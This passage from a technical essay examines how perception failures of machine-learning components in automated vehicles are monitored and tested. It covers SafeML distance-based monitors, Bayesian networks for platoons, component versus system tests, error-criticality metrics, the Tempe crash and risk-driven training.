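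The number of inputs the buffer needs was still a matter of judgement. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) calculated it for a classifier of driving styles in a simulator. They got 91 samples and raised this to 120, which is four seconds of driving, or about 56 metres at 50 km/h. The monitor separated good batches from bad ones reasonably well for a moderate driver, but its ratio of correct to false alarms was far worse for a dangerous driver. The test was also easier than it sounds, because good batches were 80% accurate and bad batches had no correct answers, so the monitor never had to detect a batch that was half wrong.

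Their classifier was right on 99.73% of the German traffic signs, which left too few errors to study, so they treated one class as outside the classifier's scope. Accuracy fell to 97.5%, and the monitor then separated correct from incorrect answers completely. But most of the incorrect answers came from the excluded class, so the result is encouraging for detecting new kinds of sign and provides little evidence that the monitor can catch misreadings of known ones.

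The threshold is a weak point in all these versions because it depends on several design choices. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) replaced the yes-or-no result with a score between 0 and 1, calibrated on batches with a rising share of corrupted images. A pedestrian detector could then apply a stricter limit to the score near a school.

### From a road sign to a system state

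In the platoon, a neural network trained on the German benchmark reads the sign. SafeML then compares the image with the training images of the class the network predicted, because the true class is unknown on the road. It compares the red, green and blue values separately.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the values in one distribution to turn it into the other:

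*W(P, Q) = inf over γ in Γ(P, Q) of ∫ ‖x − y‖ dγ(x, y)*

P and Q are the two distributions. Each γ is a plan that lists how much to move from every value x to every value y. Γ(P, Q) is the set of all plans that turn P into Q, and "inf" selects the one with the least movement. Suppose one image has pixel brightnesses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and another has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The plan with the least movement shifts every value by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1.

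To find out whether a distance is unusual, SafeML uses a bootstrap. It draws many random samples and counts the share that are at least as far from the training data as the new image is:

*p = (1 ÷ B) × Σ 1[W(Rᵢ, T) ≥ W(X, T)]*

B is the number of random samples, Rᵢ is one of them, T is the training data for the predicted class and X is the new image. The term 1[…] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 4 of 1,000 samples are at least as far away as the new image, p is 0.004.

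Each colour has its own p-value, and the smallest of the three decides whether SafeML raises its flag:

*flag = 0 if min(p for red, p for green, p for blue) > 0.01, and 1 otherwise*

This formula flags an image if its value in any one colour is unusual. The paper's explanation below the formula is inconsistent, first requiring all three colours to deviate and then only one. If the colours were independent and each gave a false alarm for 1% of familiar images, the one-colour rule would flag about 3% of those images and the three-colour rule one in a million. The difference would be smaller in practice, because the three colours usually get darker or brighter together.

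The flag and the predicted sign enter the Bayesian network as evidence. One node converts the sign into a speed limit and another compares the limit with the vehicle's speed. Further nodes represent the gap to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the distance measurements, including whether leader and follower agree. Multiplying each node's probability given its parents, the nodes that point to it, gives the probability of any complete combination of values:

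*Pr(V₁, …, Vₙ) = Pr(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × Pr(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)*

The software uses these combinations to calculate the probability of each of six system states, given what the vehicle has observed. In the most serious state, S5, the vehicle stops relying on sign recognition and falls back to a reduced form of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead.

### The four sets of probabilities

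Arshadizadeh and colleagues ran the network with and without SafeML. The columns below separate the results by whether SafeML has raised its flag and whether the vehicle is exceeding the limit the classifier has read. Without SafeML, the results match those in the two "no flag" columns.

| State and response | No flag, within limit | No flag, over limit | Flag, within limit | Flag, over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
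| S0, fully safe: drive normally | 42.5% | 10.2% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| S1, safe with uncertainty: continue and monitor | 13.7% | 9.0% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| S2, warning: drive cautiously | 11.7% | 20.5% | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| S3, elevated risk: slow down | 15.1% | 31.8% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| S4, high risk: take emergency action | 12.9% | 24.6% | 21.7% | 22.8% |
| S5, critical ML failure: fall back | 4.1% | 4.0% | 54.1% | 42.5% |

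The first column shows the danger of leaving out SafeML. If the classifier reads a 30 km/h sign as 60 and the vehicle is doing 40, the network classes the vehicle as within the limit. "Fully safe" is then the most likely state, at 42.5%, and S5 has a probability of only 4.1%. With the flag raised, S5 rises to 54.1% and the vehicle falls back, even though its speed and gap to the next vehicle look normal.

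Arshadizadeh and colleagues also show the test results behind the flag for two images that the classifier misread. It read a 70 sign as 60 in a dark, partly obscured image, and an 80 sign as 120 in the other. All six p-values were 0.0000, so SafeML would have flagged both images under either version of the rule.

### Does the network improve on the flag?

Arshadizadeh and colleagues present limited evidence for their conclusion that SafeML significantly improves the system's ability to detect and mitigate high-risk situations. The two results tables have sixteen rows but contain only the four distributions above, and two yes-or-no inputs determine which one appears. The sensor tolerances and the gap between the vehicles stayed the same throughout.

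The one-line rule "if flagged, fall back" would give the same fallback decision in every row. A ConSert could apply this rule too, since it accepts any yes-or-no evidence. Arshadizadeh and colleagues introduced probabilities because binary conditions seemed too crude for traffic, but SafeML's output enters their network as a binary flag.

A Bayesian network could do better than the rule if it combined the flag with other evidence. In an invented example, 12 of every 34 flagged signs are misread, and the vehicle has a digital map that matches 95% of correct readings and 5% of misreadings. When the map matches a flagged reading, the chance of a misreading falls from 35% to about 3%, and the vehicle could reasonably carry on. Aslansefat and colleagues suggested map data as a second source of evidence in 2021.

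Such a calculation needs realistic probabilities, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not state whether theirs are measurements, expert estimates or placeholders. Some of the resulting probabilities are hard to believe. Even when nothing is wrong, S3, S4 and S5 together have a probability of 32%, and no operator would run a platoon with a one-in-three chance of elevated risk or worse. When the flag is up, speeding lowers the combined probability of those three states from 88% to 83% and makes "fully safe" slightly more likely. If the network disregarded the speed limit because the reading was unreliable, speeding should make no difference.

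The design also guarantees part of the result. S5 is defined as the state in which the vehicle's ML perception is unreliable, so any sensible set of probabilities would make S5 more likely when the reliability flag is raised.

Some of the labels are also inconsistent. The caption of the table with SafeML describes its ten samples as misclassified, but the predicted and true classes match in four. Two of those four are signs reading 80 that the classifier read correctly but SafeML flagged. Arshadizadeh and colleagues acknowledge these false alarms and consider the fallback non-disruptive. SafeML did not flag the other two. The discussion uses them to show how a misreading can pass unchecked, although according to their labels the classifier read both correctly.

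The remaining six signs were misread and flagged. A misread limit hides speeding only if the vehicle's speed is between the true limit and the higher limit the classifier reports. By the benchmark's numbering, this happened in only two cases, where the vehicle was doing 40 km/h past a 30 sign read as 60 or 80. In another case, the vehicle was legally doing 90 past a 120 sign read as 60. A hazard model is a good place to make this distinction, but the network responds to the flag in much the same way in all six cases.

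The demonstration shows that engineers can connect a monitor for an ML component to a model of the whole vehicle, so that a warning about the sign reader changes what the vehicle does. If the model treated every reading as correct, it would have no event to trigger that response. It is still unknown whether the connection makes a platoon safer, because the published results give only the network's outputs for fixed inputs, with no data on collisions or near misses.

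### What a fair test would measure

Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on images that the classifier had got wrong. They would also have to run SafeML on correctly classified images to learn how reliably a flag indicates an error. They report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for the whole test set.

The 450 speed-limit signs that Aslansefat and colleagues tested in 2021 show why both rates matter. Their classifier misread 15 of them. Suppose a monitor flags 12 of the 15 and either 5% or 20% of the correct readings:

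| | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misread and flagged | 12 | 12 |
| Correct but flagged | 22 | 87 |
| Chance that a flagged sign is misread | 35% | 12% |

The monitor catches the same misreadings in both columns, but at the higher false-alarm rate, seven of every eight flags are wrong. The probabilities in the Bayesian network should therefore differ between the two columns.

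The test may raise many false alarms, depending on how the bootstrap draws its samples. The training images of one sign include bright and dark photographs, so their pooled pixel values cover a wide range, while a single photograph is usually either bright or dark. If the bootstrap draws individual pixels from the whole pool, nearly every random sample will resemble the pool more closely than a real photograph does, and ordinary images will get tiny p-values. Drawing whole images largely avoids this problem. Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not specify which method they used. They describe the pixel values of the misread 70 sign as narrow and sharply peaked compared with the broad training distribution, but this could also be true of many correctly read signs.

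False alarms also cause problems on the road. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a monitor by weighing the safety it adds against the availability lost to unnecessary interventions. In a platoon, a vehicle that keeps falling back may lose the short gaps that save fuel, and if it brakes sharply, the vehicles behind have to react. The timing of alarms also matters. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) counts how many time steps before a safety violation the alarm comes.

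A fair test would therefore send three versions of the platoon through the same simulated journeys, with ordinary signs as well as dark, dirty and unfamiliar ones. One version would have no monitor, one would have SafeML with the simple fallback rule, and one would have SafeML with the Bayesian network. The testers would record collisions, driving above the true speed limit, and time spent in fallback. The network would have to perform better than the simple rule on these measures to justify its extra complexity.

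Recent work on SafeML has mostly been on other topics. *Q-SafeML* (2025) extends it to machine learning on quantum computers and still lists the choice of threshold as a challenge. A September 2025 conference programme on EasyChair includes a talk on using SafeML in classifying skin lesions. Neither project is about platoons, so the missing rates would have to come from elsewhere.

### Errors on familiar-looking inputs

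Even with perfect thresholds, SafeML could only detect that an input differs from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which discusses aircraft that land by camera, explains that monitors of this type work because neural networks tend to do well on familiar data and worse on anything else. But a network can also be wrong about familiar data, and SafeML would miss those errors.

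*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) separates the two sources of failure with a simple bound:

*probability of failure ≤ f × (1 − s) + s*

Here f is the failure rate inside the intended scope, and s is the probability that the component is working outside it. For example, a car built to read German stop signs may have crossed into France. The bound assumes that the component always fails outside its scope. With f at 2% and s at 1%, the bound is 2.98%. A perfect scope monitor would remove the last term by stopping the car at the border, but the component would still fail on 2% of the German signs.

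The first SafeML study unintentionally shows that accuracy estimates based on statistical distance can be too high when the data are familiar but the classifier is unsuitable. In one of its artificial datasets, XOR, no straight line can separate the two classes, but Aslansefat and colleagues included a classifier that can draw only a straight line. On average, it was right 59% of the time, little better than guessing, although its training and test data came from the same dataset. Most of the statistical distances gave accuracy estimates between 76% and 99%.

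The same problem affects traffic-sign recognition. A 60 sign and an 80 sign have the same red ring, white background and black digits. The colour histograms that Arshadizadeh and colleagues plot show how often each brightness occurs but not where in the image, so a well-lit 80 sign that the classifier reads as 60 may look normal. SafeML flagged the dark 70 sign because of the lighting, and would probably have flagged it even if the classifier had read it correctly. In 2022, Farhad and colleagues used features from the classifier's last layer instead of raw pixels, which brings the comparison closer to what the classifier responds to. But if the last layer represents an 80 sign as a typical 60, the features will look normal too.

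Conversely, a shift in the data often does no harm. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring the safety property directly, such as whether the vehicle is about to hit something. The proposed monitor predicts how close the system will come to violating the property, with a margin of error that it adjusts as new observations arrive. Its statistical guarantee holds under any distribution shift, whereas competing methods require that there be no shift or only a limited one. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* applies this approach in two case studies, one on collisions with walls and one on collisions with other vehicles.

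*Monitor and Recover* also describes a way to repair inputs instead of rejecting them. The method applies a sequence of image corrections, such as removing noise or evening out the brightness, and recovers part of the classifier's lost accuracy. The dark 70 sign would be an obvious candidate for this kind of repair.

For the platoon, a direct monitor could measure the gap between the vehicles and raise an alarm if it shrank too fast, whatever the cause. It would not detect a misread speed limit, because a platoon can keep the correct gaps while travelling at 60 in a 30 zone. The vehicle still needs independent evidence of the limit to detect that error, from a map or another vehicle that has read the sign correctly.

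## What component-level tests miss

The third premise is that component tests omit information engineers need for a safety decision. A detector might pass such a test and still contribute to a collision, or it might score poorly because of errors that were unlikely to hurt anyone. There is evidence for both, mostly from cars. It is less clear whether this evidence supports modelling the failures or only testing the whole vehicle.

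### Steering networks that pass and then leave the lane

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) directly compares component tests with system tests on three public networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. Each network turns images from a car's front camera into a steering angle.

In the component test, Ul Haq and colleagues gave each network the images from a simulated drive and compared its steering angles with the correct ones. In the system test, the network steered the simulated car itself, so every angle changed the next camera image. They used 90 scenarios, enough to cover every pair of values for 32 attributes such as weather, road type and speed.

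A network passed the component test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the system test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. To make the limits comparable, the first was set at the steering error that would take a car one metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, and a straight line 2.5 degrees off the lane ends almost exactly one metre to the side.

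| Scenarios | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Passed the component test only | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Passed the system test only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |
| Disagreement | 45.5% | 63.3% | 60.0% |

When the component and system tests disagreed, the component test was nearly always too lenient. Across the three networks, 194 of 270 drives passed the component test, but in 150 of those the car strayed too far and failed the system test. Failing the component test was a much more reliable sign than passing it, since 74 of the 76 drives that failed it also failed the system test. The other two passed the system test only because the road was too short for the car to drift further.

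The component test was also a poor guide to which network to choose. Chauffeur passed it in 75 scenarios and Autumn in 53, but when the networks drove the car, Chauffeur passed in 18 and Autumn in 14.

In one drive, small steering errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane, although the error never reached one degree in any image. A component test misses this accumulation because each image comes from a car in the right place, regardless of the network's previous output. In a system test, an error moves the car slightly to one side, and the next error can push it further.

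Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the component-level test would be enough. Their best rule for predicting whether the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time, and the rules differed between networks. On curved roads, for example, Autumn's two tests nearly always disagreed. Chauffeur's agreed slightly more often than not, because Chauffeur tends to steer badly enough on curves to fail both.

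The exact percentages depend on the limits and the networks. The 2.5-degree limit may be too lenient, because a car whose wheels stay turned follows a curve and ends up further off course than a straight-line estimate would put it. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts but not the conclusion. The networks also drove poorly, failing 224 of the 270 system tests. Better networks would leave less room for disagreement, so the percentages are weak evidence about current vehicles. But errors can accumulate in any system whose outputs affect its next inputs.

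System tests in a simulator can also give misleading results. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale physical car with its simulated twin. Three lane-keeping networks produced statistically indistinguishable steering angles in both settings, but the cars followed noticeably different paths. Corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car than in the simulator, while images altered by an attacker did less harm on the physical car.

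Stocco and colleagues had to use another learned network to estimate the physical car's position from its camera images, so some of the difference in the paths may come from errors in that estimate. They still found the simulator useful, because the networks' uncertainty in simulation helped to predict which physical tests would go well. This let them halve the number of physical tests.

### The same recall with different runs of misses

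Recall figures also don't show whether misses come in runs, as they do for the pedestrian who keeps holding her umbrella. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 10% of images, and a hazard needs ten misses in a row. The probability that it misses all of a given ten consecutive images is 1 in 10 billion (0.1¹⁰) if misses are independent, but 3.9% (0.1 × 0.9⁹) if each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another.

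For the recall to be 90% in both cases, the detector with long runs of misses has to start them less often:

| | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a miss after a miss | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of a miss after a detection | 10% | 1.1% |
| Misses in 10,000 images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Separate runs of misses | 900 | 100 |
| Average length of a run | 1.1 images | 10 images |
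| Chance of missing ten given images in a row | 1 in 10 billion | 3.9% |

A real encounter usually lasts longer than ten images. Over 100 images, the persistent detector has roughly a one-in-three chance of missing the pedestrian ten times in a row. The independent detector's chance is still below 1 in 100 million.

The result depends heavily on how likely one miss is to follow another. The probability of ten misses in a row in a given window is about 0.02% if that likelihood is 50%, and 0.4% if it is 70%. Engineers can estimate the likelihood from recorded video without a system test, but they need a model of the braking to know that the limit is ten misses.

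Real detectors can miss the same object for many frames in a row. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, examined three detection systems on two public datasets of recorded driving, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. One system, BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar data, missed a car ahead in its own lane for 38 successive frames, or about 19 seconds. BEVFusion finds 60% of the cars in the same dataset, so if its misses were independent, the probability of missing a car in a given run of 38 frames would be less than 1 in 1,000 trillion.

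Some cars are harder to detect than others, so an average of 60% can include cars that the system finds nearly every time and cars that it hardly ever finds. Kaul and colleagues also count a car as missed if the detector puts its centre more than two metres from the true position, so the detector may have found some of the missed cars but put them in the wrong place.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

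Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. By the time it detected that a collision was imminent, only 1.2 seconds remained. The developers had also built in a one-second delay before braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone, which the investigators gave as the probable cause of the crash.

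A component test that checked only whether the sensors had detected an object would have counted Herzberg as detected for more than five seconds. A classification test would have recorded the wrong labels but not their effect on the prediction software, which was designed to discard an object's history when its label changed. The number of label changes therefore mattered as well as the accuracy of each label. If the software had labelled her a bicycle throughout, every label would have been wrong, but it could have kept her history and might have predicted her path better.

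A fault tree for this car would include "classification keeps changing" as a separate failure mode, which leads to the lost history, then the late prediction, and finally the missing brake command. To draw this path before the crash, an analyst would have needed to know how the prediction software handled a change of label.

### Errors that count against a detector but rarely matter

In a recall figure, a parked car missed 50 metres away in the next lane counts as much as a car missed ten metres straight ahead. Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake because of each error, using different measures for missed and phantom objects.

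For a missed object, they calculate the braking needed in every frame in which the detector misses it and keep the highest value, called the maximum deceleration rate. If the object moves at a constant speed, the calculation is:

*braking needed = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))*

The shuttle has a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and the distance it travels in that time is no longer available for braking. If it is driving at 5 metres per second towards someone standing 20 metres ahead, it can stop in time with gentle braking of 0.7 m/s². If the detector misses the person until they are 4 metres away, the shuttle must brake at 5 m/s². Kaul and colleagues classify a missed object as critical when the required braking is at least 4 m/s². Their full calculation also allows for an object that is speeding up or slowing down.

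For a phantom, they calculate the braking it would call for in each frame, take the average and multiply it by how long the phantom lasts:

*false speed reduction = duration × average braking*

The critical level was set at 2.5 m/s. In one recording, a phantom lasted 19 seconds and never required more than 1.6 m/s² of braking, but it scored 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. In another, a phantom that required mild braking scored 17.5 over 24 frames, while one that required more than four times as much braking scored only 9.5 because it disappeared after three frames.

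This way of adding up braking makes sense if the concern is disruption to traffic. It suits the hospital shuttle less well, because a single hard stop is enough to throw a standing patient to the floor. The score also differs from the speed a real vehicle would lose. The recorded car never slows down in response, so the calculation keeps adding braking, and the highest score in the results reaches 200 metres per second, or 720 km/h.

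Kaul and colleagues report that between 65% and 93% of the errors fall below their criticality thresholds. Their table of counts gives a somewhat higher range, from about 68% (trucks missed by BEVFusion on nuScenes) to over 99% (phantom cars on Argoverse 2). Either way, most of the errors that lower a detector's score would have required little or no hard braking.

The choice of measure can also change which detector looks better. On nuScenes, CenterPoint reported 40,172 phantom cars and AB3DMOT reported 36,239. AB3DMOT had fewer phantoms, but they lasted longer and required about 50% more unnecessary braking in total than CenterPoint's. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms, at 3,440, but it missed the most cars, and its misses had the highest total braking demand. It isn't possible to tell from these figures alone which system is safest.

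Even the critical errors are mostly less serious than they appear. Kaul and colleagues score an object if a collision is physically possible, without checking lanes or a map. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were never in the vehicle's path and were typically more than 20 metres to the side. About 22% of all missed cars are critical, so only about 2% are both critical and in the vehicle's path. They recommend using the scores to find cases worth a closer look, not to certify a vehicle.

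A low score also applies only to a single event, not to the weakness that caused it. If the shuttle's detector often misses people standing beside parked ambulances, those misses may score near zero until roadworks force the shuttle to pass close to the ambulances. Engineers should therefore keep such errors on record, like ISO's "potential" insufficiencies.

### Scores that include the harm

Other researchers have added the likely injury to the score. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies two numbers for each object that a detector may have missed. The first measures how urgent it is to detect the object. For two vehicles on a collision course, it is close to 1 when the collision is one second away and close to 0 when it is four seconds away. The second estimates how badly a collision would injure people, using statistical models of past accidents. For a pedestrian,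 it depends on the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age.

In one scenario, a car approaches an intersection, fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left, and hits it. As the two vehicles get closer, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the car detects most other objects and the missed vehicle counts as only one error.

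They also score object detection and lane detection together. A missed object counts as more serious if the car has misjudged its lane so badly that the object is inside its estimated lane. Separate component tests would record both errors, but not that the lane error made the missed object more dangerous.

Across 159 accident scenarios, average recall was 95%, while the object safety score averaged 0.70 and went as low as 0.02. Gamerdinger and colleagues simulated the sensors with statistical models rather than trained detectors, so the results show how the score responds to errors, not how safe current detectors are. The score gives the worst error 16 times the weight of an ordinary one, which is a design choice. The score can help rank detectors, but a score of 0.70 can't be converted into a number of collisions per million kilometres.

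Kaul and colleagues describe several related measures, some of which weight each object by its position or the time until a possible collision. Philion and colleagues instead measure how far the detector's errors change a planned path. Each measure of this kind assumes what an error would lead to, whether braking, injury or a different route, so using one already puts a small part of a hazard model into the component test.

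### Training a detector on the errors that matter

Engineers can also use such a model before the detector exists. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculate how dangerous each error would be in each situation and train the detector to avoid the worst ones. Their risk function is:

*ρ(s, ε) = the average future cost in the worst outcomes, after error ε in state s*

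The state s contains whatever matters for the next decision, such as the distance to another aircraft and its relative speed. The cost represents the harm, and α determines what share of the outcomes goes into the average. The function averages all outcomes when α is 0 and only the worst 20% when α is 0.8.

Suppose the shuttle misses a pedestrian in one image at 15 metres. In 90% of the possible continuations it still stops in time, and in 10% it hits her. If a collision counts as 1 and a safe stop as 0, the average over all outcomes is 0.1, but the average over the worst 20% is 0.5, because half of those are collisions. What happens after the miss depends on the controller and on how often the detector makes further errors, so the calculation needs a model of both.

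Corso and colleagues used this function in two ways. They added it to the quantity that training minimises:

*training loss = ordinary error + λ × ρ(s, ε)*

The constant λ sets the weight of the risk. They also collected more training images from situations in which an error makes a large difference:

*weight of state s = (risk of the worst error in s) − (risk with no error in s)*

If a collision is inevitable whether or not the detector works, the risk is high in both cases, so the weight is close to zero. The weight is highest when there is just enough time to avoid a collision if the detector responds now. An ordinary component test with evenly chosen images gives these moments the same weight as any others.

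In the first test of the method, a network estimates the lean of a simulated pole from blurred camera images, and a controller uses the estimate to keep the pole upright. If the pole leans slightly to the right and the network overestimates the lean, the controller still pushes it back. If the network underestimates the lean by the same amount, its estimate is that the pole is upright, and the controller does nothing. Ordinary training penalises both errors equally. Adding the risk term raised the average time before the pole fell from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500.

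The more realistic test used a camera system that detects other aircraft so that its own aircraft can climb or descend in time. Corso and colleagues simulated 1,000 encounters that would each have ended in a near mid-air collision (within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally) without avoiding action. Choosing the training images by risk cut near collisions by 33% compared with a detector trained on evenly distributed images. Adding the risk term to the loss as well brought the reduction to 37%, so most of the gain came from the choice of images.

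The result comes from a simulation with three training runs per method, in which the aircraft flew straight unless the avoidance system intervened. Corso and colleagues counted only missed aircraft when calculating risk, because they considered false alarms a matter of efficiency. That choice would be wrong for the shuttle, which carries standing passengers. They also assumed that the chance of an error depends only on the current state, so their model would treat repeated failures to detect a woman with an umbrella as independent errors.

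Even so, this is stronger evidence for the third premise than a comparison of scores would be, because the detectors trained with the risk function avoided collisions that the baseline detector didn't. The function also contains the parts of an explicit failure representation: an error, the likelihood of further errors, and the resulting harm.

### The case for just testing the whole system

A sceptic can accept all these results and still see no need to model the failures. Ul Haq and colleagues let networks with good component scores drive, and found 150 bad drives without using a fault tree or a list of failure modes. If component tests are misleading, engineers could spend their money on system tests instead and ignore the network's inner workings as long as the vehicle behaved safely.

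A failure model can miss the same problem as a component test. Suppose an engineer had analysed one of the steering networks and entered "average steering error above 2.5 degrees" as a failure in her fault tree. The average error was smaller than that in all 150 of those drives, so the event would never have occurred, and the tree would have left out the main cause of the danger, which was accumulating errors. She would have had to think of that cause herself or discover it by driving.

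Only a system test, in simulation or on the road, shows how the components behave together, including through links that nobody knows about. For example, it can reveal that changing a pedestrian's label deletes the pedestrian's history, even if the testers had never considered this, provided that one of their scenarios triggers it.

But a system test may show that the shuttle hit a pedestrian in run 412 without showing whether the detector missed her, the controller discarded a correct report or the brakes responded too slowly. To choose a remedy, engineers have to trace the failure back through the recorded data. When they record the chain of causes so that they can check for it in other runs, they are building a failure model.

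System tests also can't be run until the system is built, but a supplier could have received Pai's recall requirement for the taxiing aid before training a network. Corso and colleagues can likewise start with an assumed error model when no detector exists, and put more weight on the worst outcomes because the assumption may be wrong. If engineers wait for system tests, they may learn that the detector isn't good enough only after they have paid for it.

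The third difficulty is the number of possible tests. The 32 attributes that Ul Haq and colleagues varied can be combined in more than 2³² ways, or over four billion. At one minute per simulation, running them all would take about 8,000 years, and some of their simulations took 20 to 30 minutes. Their 90 scenarios covered every pair of values but could easily have missed a hazard that needs three or four particular conditions at once. With a failure model, an engineer can calculate the effect of an untested combination, as with the camera and the lidar in fog. The accuracy of the result depends on the assumptions about how the parts interact, so the most important assumptions are worth checking in a system test.

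The two approaches would therefore work best together, with engineers using the model to choose which failures to try and the tests to see what those failures lead to. None of these studies proves that this finds more hazards than spending the same money on system tests alone. Two teams could check this by analysing the same vehicle with equal budgets, one with a failure model and one without, and comparing how many hazards each found and how many it could fix.

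### Searching for the edge of the hazard

Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) combine the two approaches in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*. They consider fault trees and HAZOP insufficient for finding every hazard, because the components interact in complicated ways and the learned ones are opaque. Their method still varies and analyses the ML component's outputs, but uses a computer to search for the dangerous ones.

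In their study, Pylot, an open-source driving system, drives a car in the CARLA simulator. The search algorithm chooses a scenario, including the road, weather, time of day and number of pedestrians. It also replaces the detector's output with up to two made-up objects, each with a type, position, size, and start and end time. The rest of the driving system reacts to these objects as if they were real detections. A run is unsafe if the car comes within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.

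The search doesn't use a trained detector, so its results still apply after the developers retrain or replace theirs. The search must be repeated if they change the planner or the brakes.

Pedestrians in the simulator move partly at random, so the same combination of scenario and outputs can be safe in one run and unsafe in the next. Sharifi and colleagues therefore group similar combinations and estimate the share in each group that is unsafe. They define the boundary as the region where this share is about 10%. The aim is for a monitor on the vehicle to later recognise when the vehicle is nearing the boundary and switch to a safer mode.

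Each combination of a scenario and detector outputs has 29 numbers, too many to search evenly. The algorithm keeps separate sets of scenarios and detector outputs, and simulates them in pairs. It is most likely to keep the members that produce results closest to the boundary, which it recombines and alters for the next round. It can therefore improve the two sets separately while still evaluating them together.

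Sharifi and colleagues compared the method with a random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves scenarios and outputs as a single set. The table gives the average number of clearly different combinations found near the boundary in ten repetitions. The left column is the greatest permitted difference from the 10% share, including the margin of error:

| Permitted difference | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Sharifi and colleagues |
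|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 percentage points | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 4.5 percentage points | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 9 percentage points | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 percentage points | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

Their method found two to three times as many combinations as the genetic algorithm in most cases. Under the strictest limit in the table, only the genetic algorithm found any, probably because it concentrates its simulations in a few places, which makes its estimates there more precise. Their method's wider spread is more useful for a monitor that has to cover many situations.

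The search takes a lot of computing time. Each repetition ran 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each, and the whole comparison took more than 1,800 hours. The comparison covered only one driving system in city traffic and one safety requirement. Sharifi and colleagues did not build the monitor, so the number of hazards that one based on these results would prevent is still unknown.

Some of the invented outputs may be errors that no real detector would make. Sharifi and colleagues argue that these are harmless because the vehicle will never encounter them. That is reasonable for a monitor, but an engineer who wants to know what to fix would waste time on them. The search also leaves out some errors that real systems make. Each invented object keeps one label and moves steadily from its first position to its last, so the search hardly covers the repeated relabelling that preceded the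 Tempe crash.

For the shuttle, a search like this could show that a phantom pedestrian near a bend is dangerous when another vehicle is following closely. To decide whether to retrain the detector, slow the shuttle before the bend or change nothing, the engineer would also need to know whether the detector produces such a phantom once a day or once in ten years, which the search would not show.

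## Where the failure probabilities come from

The shuttle's engineer has to know how often the detector reports the phantom near the bend before she can weigh it against other risks. The fourth premise, that she can get such numbers, is the hardest of the four to defend.

### A rate for a component in its surroundings

An engineer can look up the failure rate of a brake valve. Manufacturers run many identical valves until they wear out, and the measured rate applies to the next valve of the same type if it works under similar conditions.

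Software does not wear out. Its failure rate depends on the inputs it receives, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. At the time, nobody could use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

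A component's overall failure rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives, even when its failure rate on each kind of input is known exactly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. With Germany's mix of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Similarly, the shuttle's camera misses 8.5% of pedestrians at a site where 10% of them appear in fog, but it would miss 12% at a site where 20% do.

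Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) suggests treating an ML component like a hardware part whose failure probability varies with temperature. This is difficult because engineers who know that temperature affects a valve may not know that umbrellas affect a detector.

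### The rule of three

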